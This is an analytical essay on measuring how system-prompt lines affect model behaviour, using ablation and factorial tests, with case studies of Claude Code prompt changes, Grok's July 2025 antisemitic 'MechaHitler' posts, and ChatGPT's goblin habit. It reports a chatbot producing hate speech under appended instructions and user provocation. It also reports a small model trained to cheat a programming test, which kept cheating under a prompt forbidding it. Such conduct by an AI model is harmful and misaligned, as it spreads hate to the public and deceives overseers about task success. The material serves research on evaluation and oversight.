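Removing A from a prompt with both lines raises the score by 4 points, from 65 to 69. Removing B instead also raises it by 4. These gains add up to 8 points, although the two lines together lower the score by only 5. Adding each line alone to a prompt with neither lowers the score by 1 point, or 2 in all. These measurements are all correct, because A lowers the score by 1 point without B and by 4 points with it.

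A 2×2 factorial test runs all four prompts, so it measures the interaction directly, as 65 − 69 − 69 + 70 = −3. Together, the two lines lower the score by 3 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This estimate combines the noise of four scores, so detecting an interaction of that size takes about 7,550 tasks per prompt if each prompt gets its own tasks. Pairing tasks across prompts reduces this number too.

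To divide the 5-point loss between the lines, the engineer can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the reduction in score from adding each line over every order in which the lines could have been added. A lowers the score by 1 point if added first and 4 if added second, so its share is 2.5, and B's is the same. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) sets out the properties that single out this method: the shares add up to the total, a line that never changes the score gets nothing, and two lines that always contribute equally get equal shares. But the shares only divide the total. Deleting A from the full prompt will recover 4 points, not 2.5, so the engineer should use 4 when deciding whether to delete it.

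Line ablation can also miss an instruction that matters. Anthropic says its older prompts sometimes explained a tool both in the system prompt and in the tool's description. If either copy is enough, removing one changes nothing. An engineer who tests them one at a time will conclude that both are useless, and could do harm by deleting both.

Even a single component can have two effects that largely cancel out. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that queries databases with the help of a translation tool. For one model and type of database, success was only 6.6 points higher with the tool than without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tool also showed the agent the names of the database's tables and columns, so the researchers tested replacing the tool with a plain lookup of those names. Access to the names raised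 success by 24.9 points, while the translation itself lowered it by 18.3.

Interactions between instructions can be large. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested 27 combinations of output format, persona and urgency on 164 programming problems. For GPT-4o-mini, the separate effects of a JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency predicted a score of 85.4%, but the combination scored 73.2%, about the same as the 73.8% the model scored with none of the three. The two GPT-4.1 models did not show this pattern.

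The size of that shortfall is uncertain because every prediction in the study depends on the same baseline score. Each prediction adds three single-instruction scores and subtracts the baseline twice. If the 73.8% baseline was two points too low by chance, all eight predictions for that model were four points too high. The shortfall in all eight combinations is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

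Testing every interaction in a real prompt isn't practical. Mason counted 1,490 lines in one version of Claude Code's prompt, which makes about 1.1 million pairs. Researchers can instead choose the comparisons that bear on their question. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied four features of an instruction file. A full factorial test would have needed 120 conditions, but the study tested the four main effects and only three of the interactions. When a revision changes several lines at once, the natural candidates for testing are those lines and any older lines on the same subject.

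### Separating the parts of a small revision

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, tested parts of a revision of this kind separately. They wanted to know whether a rival method had performed badly only because its prompt needed work, so they added an instruction to use plain punctuation, a second worked example, and a sentence on what to do if the model had no tools available. The revised prompt did worse on some tasks, so they also tested one prompt with only the punctuation instruction and another with only the extra example. They gave all four prompts to the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the same questions.

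| Task and grading | Original | All three changes | Punctuation only | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial multiplication, exact text | 52.7% | 36.4% | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Polynomial multiplication, mathematical equivalence | 68.0% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 59.6% |
| Bitwise arithmetic, exact text | 55.0% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| Bitwise arithmetic, numerical value | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

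In the bitwise arithmetic results, the prompt's wording changed how the model formatted its answers but had no detectable effect on its arithmetic. The prompt appeared to have a large effect because the grader had marked correct answers wrong when they left out the prefix "0x". The effect disappeared when Tam and colleagues compared the numbers themselves.

The original prompt scored higher on polynomial multiplication under both grading methods, but the apparent interaction between the changes depends on the method. With exact matching, the punctuation instruction lowers the score by 6.9 points and the example lowers it by 1.4, which add up to about half of the 16.3 points lost with the full revision. With mathematical equivalence, they lower it by 13.5 and 8.4 points, which add up to more than the 14.9 points lost with the full revision. These results suggest that the changes made each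 other worse under exact matching but had overlapping effects under mathematical equivalence.

The experiment cannot settle this because no prompt combines the punctuation instruction and the example without the sentence about missing tools. Tam and colleagues left that sentence out of the separate tests because their software always supplies some tools, but the model still reads it, so it could have had an effect. They made 23 comparisons with the original prompt across eight tasks, so about one false positive is expected. Several of their significant results have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 and could be chance. The losses on polynomial multiplication from the full revision and from the punctuation instruction are much too large to be chance, with p-values below 0.0001 when graded by equivalence.

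A factorial test can also attribute an improvement to something other than the prompt. *Knowing the Store* (2026) redesigned an agent's memory after a disappointing pilot, adding information to its index and making two changes to the prompt. It varied the three changes separately and found that the new index information raised the score by 0.198 on average. The prompt changes moved the score by +0.013 and −0.019, neither distinguishable from zero. Comparing only the old and new systems would have attributed the gain to all three changes together.

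### Anthropic's new controls on prompt changes

After the April investigation, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and would continue its line ablations. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Instructions written for one model will now go only to that model. The length limit, written for Opus 4.7, had also reached users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. More employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout.

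Testing every edit on every model will produce many false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations on each of three models, an edit with no effect has a 95% chance of triggering at least one alarm at the 5% significance level. If engineers act only on alarms that recur in the same direction on a fresh set of tasks, their chance of acting on a false alarm falls to about 7%.

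## Grok, July 2025: testing lines of a prompt and replaying old versions

Nine months before Anthropic's investigation, xAI used line ablation to explain a much more public failure. Its chatbot Grok replies in public threads on the social network X when users type "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025, the bot praised Adolf Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had revised the bot's instructions twice in the preceding days, but outsiders could see only one revision.

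They could see that one because of an earlier incident. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. Gruber (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that "an unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 AM on 14 May had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. This attribution is convincing even without an experiment, because an inserted instruction on that topic can explain why Grok answered a question about a pitcher's pay by talking about South Africa, and a change in what users were asking can't.

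Czopek (2025) reports that xAI afterwards promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where people share code and its revision history, and to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. An employee had already made an unapproved edit in February, instructing the bot to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation.

### Two revisions and a shutdown

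The public revision on 6 July added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. According to xAI, the second revision happened by accident at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, when engineers updated code upstream of the bot and the new code appended deprecated instructions to what the model received. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 PM the next day, about 16 hours later.

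| Date (Pacific time) | Event | Visible in the public repository? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" and media-bias lines | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update appends the deprecated instructions | No |
| 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X | No |
| 8 July | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 9 July | xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 | No |
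| 11 July | xAI publishes its explanation and a new prompt | The prompt only |
| 15 July | xAI announces further edits to correct Grok 4 | Yes |

Some of these dates are uncertain by a day, which matters because the two revisions were only a day or two apart. A programmer quoted in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) puts the first edit on Monday 7 July. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) puts the deletion on Tuesday 8 July, but Neumann and colleagues date the recorded change to 9 July.

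### Which lines caused the posts

Most outside observers blamed lines in the prompt that xAI had published. On 10 July, Willison's best guess was the media-bias and "politically incorrect" lines. This was reasonable, since xAI had added the "politically incorrect" line just before the posts and deleted it just after them. Two days later he added that xAI had blamed different lines, which did not appear in its published prompt history.

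xAI's full statement, reposted as *groks instructies*, lists eleven appended instructions. The company said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three of them as responsible. The first described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". In xAI's account, these lines led the bot to put being engaging ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

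xAI disclosed the lines and its interpretation of them, but none of the results. It did not publish the test posts, the number of runs, the grading rule, or how often the bot produced extremist replies with and without each line. Readers also can't tell whether the engineers removed the lines one at a time or together. Since lines can interact, the claim that all three were responsible could mean that each did some harm alone or that the harm needed all of them. The statement even quotes the second line as "follow the tone and context", words that do not occur in it.

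A bigger gap is that it is unclear which version of the prompt the engineers removed lines from. For the whole 16 hours, the bot apparently had both the public "politically incorrect" line and the deprecated line about offending people, which give similar advice. xAI deleted the public line on the day it began investigating. If its engineers ran the ablations after that deletion, on the changed prompt, they never tested the combination that was live, and the deprecated line would have looked more important than it was. The clean test is a 2×2 factorial design, which would run the same model on the same threads with both the public line and the deprecated text, with each alone, and with neither. xAI has published both texts, so outsiders could attempt this, though without the company's exact set-up.

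The timing of the replies is a rougher test of xAI's account. Before 11 PM on 7 July, the public line had been in force without the deprecated text for somewhere between several hours and two days. Extremist replies from that window would be strong evidence against the account. The replies that Czopek collects date from 8 July, which is consistent with it. But some of the worst were responses to a troll account's post about children who had died in a Texas flood, so their timing could also reflect when that post reached the bot.

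Later events are also weak evidence that the public line was not a sufficient cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the prompt xAI published after the incident still encouraged politically incorrect claims, now if they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence". Press coverage of the following week describes no second wave of posts like those in the incident. The comparison is loose because the line returned with new advice on handling provocation, and xAI had also launched a new model and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it.

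Other observers doubted that any prompt could fully explain the behaviour. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt edit doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a shift in training was a more likely cause than the deleted line. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* passes on two other suggestions. One is that xAI had trained the model on the "divisive facts" that Musk had asked X users to send in. The other is that Grok 4 was already running on X before its launch. The evidence for this is that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 was later found to consult Musk's opinions.

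xAI said the problem was independent of the underlying model and that no other service using its models was affected. If those services ran the same weights as the bot on X, training alone cannot explain the posts. Bicking's point survives this, however. The deprecated text may have caused the change on 8 July while the model's training determined how far a few lines could push it. Giving the same text to a model from another company would test that, and a harmless result would not clear the text of blame for what happened on X.

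The confusion has persisted in later accounts. The Decoder's article on the apology describes the outdated instructions using the wording of the public prompt line. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July posts, but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident.

### Hostile threads and the effect of the text

Musk first said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. The second explanation is more useful because it includes both the system prompt and the users' provocation as causes. For example, an instruction to reflect the tone of a post is an instruction to be abusive in a thread full of abuse, but does little harm in a thread about gardening.

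So the effect of the deprecated text depended on the input. Suppose it made 10% of replies in hostile threads extremist and had no effect elsewhere. If one thread in a hundred is hostile, the bot produces one extremist reply per thousand. If people hear about the bot's behaviour and provoke it until one thread in five is hostile, the rate rises twentyfold, to one in fifty, without any change to the text.

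Something like this seems to have happened on 8 July. xAI said it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage". The bot's replies also stayed in public threads, where they could become context for its next reply. A count of extremist posts by hour would therefore mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of the crowd it attracted. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also mentions Nazi references that nobody had provoked. These would be particularly informative in an ablation, because they would show what the prompt did without a hostile thread.

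The bot may also have copied users' tone without the deprecated line. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public conversations with the bot, includes one in which a user swore at Grok and it swore heavily while explaining why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. If that exchange took place outside the 16 hours, some of the mirroring came from other instructions or from training. xAI's claim depends on how much the line added to the mirroring.

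Ordinary pre-release tests could easily have missed all this. xAI says it checks the bot's prompt against the range of personas found on X. But testing the intended prompt cannot show what happens when code appends eleven more instructions, and typical traffic includes few of the threads where those instructions matter.

After deleting the text, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies and reported that the problem was resolved. Those threads are the right kind of input, but the test also needs a comparison with the old version. Engineers had picked the threads because the bot had misbehaved in them, and since its replies are partly random, many would go better on a second try even without a fix. If a thread produces an extremist reply 10% of the time, then 20 such threads run once each have a 12% chance of producing none, even with the old text in place. Running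 the old and new versions on the same threads would show how much of the improvement came from the fix. It wouldn't isolate the effect of deleting the text, since xAI said it had also refactored the whole system.

### Carryover through web search

Removing the deprecated instructions didn't undo all their effects. After xAI had removed them, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. Grok 4 was officially a different model from the one that had produced the posts.

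xAI responded on 15 July by revising the prompt again. Willison (2025) reproduces the new rule, which says that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and that the model should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later extended it to cover users who explicitly ask for a search.

This kind of carryover can mislead an investigator who compares the bot before and after the deletion. They will still find some of the old behaviour afterwards and may conclude that the deleted lines weren't responsible. An ablation with web search switched off will miss the lingering effect entirely. Restoring an old prompt also doesn't restore the old behaviour if the model can now read about an incident that hadn't happened when the prompt was first in use.

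Grok 4 had a second habit that seemed to come from its prompt. When asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Its published prompt contained no instruction to do so. Willison suggested that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's views to guide its answers. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, produced a longer answer that drew on a range of sources.

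xAI added a line requiring answers based on "independent analysis", and said that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. If the new line stopped the searches, that would show only that a prompt could suppress them. It would not show that an earlier prompt had caused them, any more than a painkiller's success shows that a headache came from a lack of painkillers.

### Replaying archived prompts on 41 political questions

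*The New York Times* used the public archive for another kind of test. It gave Grok prompts that xAI had used on different dates and, with each one, asked 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It did this through the API, which lets a program query a model directly. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and several of the answers.

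| Prompt in use | What the test found |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Declined to say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016, for lack of "neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Answered that the number of genders is potentially infinite |
| 11 July | Called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there are two |
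| None (the version sold to businesses) | Gave much more neutral answers overall, similar to ChatGPT or Gemini |

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* passage that FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that answers had become more conservative since May, moved clearly to the left with the first update after the antisemitic posts, and moved back within days.

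That brief move to the left helps with the earlier dispute. The first published change after the posts deleted the "politically incorrect" line. If that change altered nothing else, the *Times* had in effect tested the public prompt with and without the line, and the line did push answers to ordinary political questions to the right. This fits the complaints Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on the morning of 8 July about answers such as one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. The public edit therefore seems likely to have caused much of the general tilt, and the deprecated text most of the extremist posts. The public line that observers blamed for those posts probably did affect Grok, but mainly in its answers to ordinary political questions.

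The overall count, with 21 answers moving right and 14 moving left, doesn't by itself establish that Grok's answers to political questions in general became more conservative, even if the answers to the 41 questions moved as reported. If you flipped 35 coins, you would get a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The pattern by topic is more interesting, because a single push to the right would be unlikely to move answers on abortion and discrimination to the left.

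The later results also can't be assigned to single lines, because the 11 July prompt combined new instructions to act more independently and to distrust the mainstream media with permission to be politically incorrect. The version without a prompt shows that the prompts as a whole account for much of the slant. The Decoder calls the slant a deliberate editorial choice. Musk's public complaints about Grok's answers support that reading, but the experiment measures only the prompts' effect, not the intent behind them.

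### Whether the API matched the bot on X

Replaying prompts on a single model is a good way to estimate how a change of text affects that model. It is a less reliable way to reconstruct what people on X saw, because xAI changed the model on 9 July. Running the May prompt on a later model shows only how that later model would have answered under May's instructions.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, measured how far Grok's API and web versions can differ. They asked each version to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100, and repeated the test on four occasions.

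| Date | Model | Mean score on the web | Mean score through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23 to 24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14 to 15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In late November the API was an excellent guide to the web version, but less than three months later, under the same model name, it was useless for that purpose. The February mean of 5.5 comes from 15 runs, of which 13 returned a bare zero and the other two returned 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues read the zeros as a malfunction rather than a judgement. Two control statements, one of mainstream evolutionary theory and one of a refuted theory, received sensible scores throughout.

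Scarso and colleagues attribute the jump in early November to an undocumented change in configuration, but they do not know what changed. It may have been the prompt, since Musk reposted a claim on 7 November that xAI was updating Grok's system prompts. xAI may instead have started sending web users to a faster model, Grok 4 Fast. When the researchers tested that model through the API later that month, it scored 70.0, almost exactly the web version's score after the jump.

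These gaps probably overstate the problem for the *Times*. Scarso and colleagues describe no system prompt in their API calls, so part of the difference may come from leaving out the prompt, which the *Times* included. But the archived prompt is only part of what the bot on X receives. The bot answers inside threads, with search results and any other text the software inserts, while a survey question arrives alone. If the API model could search the web during the test, it could also have found pages written after the date it was supposed to represent.

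xAI updated the repository by hand, and it never contained the deprecated instructions, so replaying the published prompts cannot recreate the bot that called itself MechaHitler. The *Times* answer about potentially infinite genders is dated 8 July, the same day the live bot was praising Hitler. Tests that look only at outputs can reveal some unpublished edits, but they don't identify the line responsible. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reports that such tests detected all 37 altered prompts in a trial on Grok 4.

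To check a replay against the live system, a tester could take questions that people publicly asked Grok on a given date, put them to the API model with that date's prompt and the surrounding thread, and compare its answers with Grok's public replies. One pair of answers already suggests caution. In June the live bot told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", whereas the API model with the May prompt declined to compare the two sides. This mismatch proves little, because the questions differed and the prompt may have changed in between, but a few hundred matched questions would show how far to trust the rest of the replay.

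## ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality: a prompt whose effects spread through training

After xAI deleted Grok's deprecated instructions, their effects persisted on the web. A system prompt can also have lasting effects on a model's weights if the developer trains the model with that prompt in place. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT had begun putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, and OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional personality called "Nerdy".

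When users selected Nerdy, the system prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to enjoy the world's strangeness and undercut pretension with playful language. The passages OpenAI published don't mention goblins or any other creature, so a reviewer could hardly have predicted the problem from them.

### A 78-fold difference between two groups of responses

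OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" asked for the word to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures alone are weak evidence about the cause, since either a new model or a popular new fantasy game could produce such a rise.

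Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI divided the traffic by personality and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives their relative rates:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342

ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly. That is convincing, although a trend among people who choose Nerdy could still have contributed.

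Users chose the personality themselves, so the ratio does not isolate the prompt's effect. Someone who selects "Nerdy" is probably more likely than average to ask about fantasy games, where goblins are common. If these users would have seen three times as many goblin mentions as other people even with the default personality, then the "Nerdy" personality would have multiplied their mentions by 26, not 78. They may also have used GPT-5.4 more than other people, in which case the ratio includes some of the difference between models.

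Comparing the two groups within one model and one topic would reduce these problems, and sending the same requests to the same model under both prompts would remove them. Graders would still need to read some of the responses, because a word count would include answers about goblins as well as verbal tics. When OpenAI looked for other overused animals, it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

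Even that experiment would measure the prompt's effect on a model that OpenAI had already trained with that prompt. A model without that training might respond to the same text by joking about physics, without mentioning goblins.

### The reward that favoured creatures

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

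The audit compared answers to the same task, so high scores for fantasy tasks can't explain the reward's apparent preference for creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a rival explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander's guess that a couple of human raters loved goblin-like imagery and that training exaggerated their taste. OpenAI traced the preference to the reward for one personality but doesn't explain how that reward came to favour creatures, so raters' taste could still be part of the answer.

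The strength of the 76.2% figure as evidence depends on the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the reward were unbiased, so that each dataset was equally likely to favour creatures or not, 16 or more would favour them 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI noticed this reward because it stood out from others, and with ten unbiased rewards, the chance that at least one would favour creatures in 16 or more datasets is about one in eight. If there were 42 datasets, with 32 favouring creatures, the chance of a result at least that strong from a single unbiased reward would fall to about 1 in 2,000.

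An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured whimsy in general rather than goblins in particular. Researchers could test this by replacing the creature in each answer with something dull and scoring the answer again. Either preference would explain the rise in goblins, since training reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers contain. But the remedy depends on which it was, because a reward for whimsy could promote other creatures after engineers filtered out goblins. OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tic words.

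### Growth with and without the prompt

The audit could explain the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of all mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate during training in samples with and without the prompt. As the rate rose in samples with the prompt, it rose by nearly the same proportion in those without it, so the habit had spread beyond the personality that OpenAI was rewarding.

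Two rates can grow by the same proportion and still be far apart. Suppose the share of answers mentioning goblins rises from 1% to 4% with the prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Both rates quadruple, but the first is still a hundred times the second. This would happen if training added about the same amount to the log-odds of a creature appearing, log[p / (1 − p)], whatever the prompt, because adding 1.39 to the log-odds roughly quadruples any small probability.

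This training raised the rates in both conditions. If the ratio between them hardly changed during the training, it must have come from the prompt's effect on the starting model or from earlier training.

The parallel growth in both rates is good evidence that the habit was not confined to the prompt, but weaker evidence that it spread from the prompt. Another reward that favoured whimsical metaphors everywhere would also raise both rates together. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out. A more direct test would train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count mentions of goblins when the prompt is absent. OpenAI does not report such a test.

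Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on small open models. They collected answers that all mentioned goblins, trained separate copies of a model on them under different system prompts, and tested each copy under other prompts. When they trained with the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the share of the model's answers that mentioned goblins was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. Goblin mentions carried over to other prompts much more when the training prompt was generic. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

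The first result and OpenAI's finding can both be true because they use different scales. A rise from 0.01% to 0.04% is a quadrupling in OpenAI's terms, but an increase of only 0.03 percentage points. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, a habit 78 times as common under one prompt might also count as narrow.

Their experiments also show that the order of training matters. The figures below are averages over three persona prompts.

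| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate under the persona prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without a system prompt, then under the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone left the rate of the habit under other prompts at 0.4%. When the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same training raised that rate from 46.4% to 68.0%.

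This fits the feedback loop that OpenAI describes. Rewards make goblins more common in the model's answers. Developers then reuse some of those answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, so the model becomes more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". If developers remove the original prompt when they reuse an answer, as they may when generating examples from a model spec, the next model learns to mention goblins even without the prompt. OpenAI does not say whether the reused answers kept the Nerdy prompt.

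Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, whereas in OpenAI's models it began in reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a test that the model could cheat. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. So a behaviour rewarded under one prompt can spread fully to others, at least in a small model.

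They also limited the spread by penalising changes during training in how the model answered without a system prompt. In the goblin experiment with the generic prompt, this reduced the rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60%.

### Withdrawing the personality

OpenAI withdrew Nerdy on 17 March 2026 and moved its users to the default personality. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) gives the reason as "to simplify options and improve response quality", without mentioning goblins. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before answering, then mentioned goblins less often. The withdrawal works as a reversal test, in which investigators remove a suspected cause and check whether the behaviour goes away.

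If former Nerdy users began seeing goblins at the same rate as everyone else, the earlier figures imply that every 100 mentions would fall to 33.3 + 2.5 × 0.342 ≈ 34, a drop of about 66%. A smaller drop would suggest that part of the 78-fold ratio came from the users themselves. The prediction is only approximate for GPT-5.4 Thinking, because the original shares cover all ChatGPT responses.

Former Nerdy users provide a better comparison than the traffic as a whole. Because they did not choose to lose the personality, comparing their responses just before and after 17 March largely removes the problem of self-selection. If their goblin rate fell from 78 times everyone else's to 3 times, the prompt had been multiplying it by about 26. OpenAI hasn't published this comparison.

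Some carryover would remain even then, because an old conversation may already contain many mentions of goblins, and ChatGPT can also retrieve details from a user's past chats. One commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins, and it then mentioned them in every other turn of that thread.

Other changes made around the same time make the drop harder to attribute to Nerdy's withdrawal. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March and moved its existing conversations to newer models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. On 17 March, the day Nerdy disappeared, it redesigned the menu for choosing a model, which may have changed who used GPT-5.4 Thinking. The next day it made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit. The company's chart of goblin mentions shows a one-week average, which spreads a sudden drop over a week, so it cannot separate the effects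 of changes made a day apart. Still, none of these other changes is obviously connected with goblins, and a large drop would most likely be due to the withdrawal.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The prompt therefore didn't have to be present for the habit to appear. To see why this is compatible with the earlier drop, let *r*(text, weights) be the rate of goblin mentions for a given mix of requests. The withdrawal changed only the text:

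*r*(Nerdy, GPT-5.4) → *r*(default, GPT-5.4)

The model's weights still contained what it had learned with the Nerdy prompt. Measuring the effect of that learning would require comparing *r*(default, GPT-5.5) with the rate for a copy of GPT-5.5 trained without the Nerdy reward or any answers it had promoted. No such copy is known to exist. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the rise is what we would expect if its explanation is correct. But GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.4 in many other ways, any of which could have contributed.

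Evidence from outside ChatGPT also suggests the habit was in the weights. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site for comparing models, which saw the same pattern in its own traffic without any instruction against mentioning creatures.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the data. If a future model rarely mentions goblins, it will be difficult to tell how much each change contributed.

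### An instruction against goblins

Neither change could affect GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had already trained it. When employees testing the model in Codex noticed it mentioning goblins, the company added a line to Codex's instructions to suppress the habit, which an earlier prompt had helped to create. The line, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 28 April, bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

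A prompt may only partly suppress what a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. The trained model accepted all of them when it had no system prompt, and still accepted 26.2% when a prompt told it to refuse them. Before this training, it had accepted none.

OpenAI published a command that lets anyone run Codex without the ban. It takes GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. Testers can use it for a line ablation, comparing Codex's behaviour with and without those lines. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the ban appeared twice in the prompt, so deleting only one copy might have had no effect, but the command removes both. It would also remove anything else on those lines, so a tester should compare the two files first,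 and should save them because Codex refreshes its instructions from a server.

Comparing GPT-5.5 with an older model inside Codex would be a poor substitute, because their prompts differ too. *Harness Engineering* found that each model gets its own prompt, and that GPT-5.5's has a longer personality section than GPT-5.2's and lacks some of its rules. The personality section might itself encourage the model to mention goblins.

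The ablation would need more runs than most people would be willing to do. If goblins appeared in 1% of responses without the ban and 0.2% with it, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 1,460 responses under each version. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a test with ten. The author asked five GPT models what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, first with no system prompt and then with the full Codex prompt. GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in either condition. The author took the scarcity of goblins in this and similar tests as evidence against a cause in training, and OpenAI reported such a cause shortly afterwards. But a model that mentions goblins in 26% of its answers would still mention none in ten answers about 5% of the time.

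Ten runs were enough to show that the Codex prompt changed whether the models called goblins good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers to ten. The prompt contains much more than the ban on goblins, but asking the same question after running OpenAI's command would show whether the ban was responsible.

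## OpenAI's Model Spec: separating a new text from a new model

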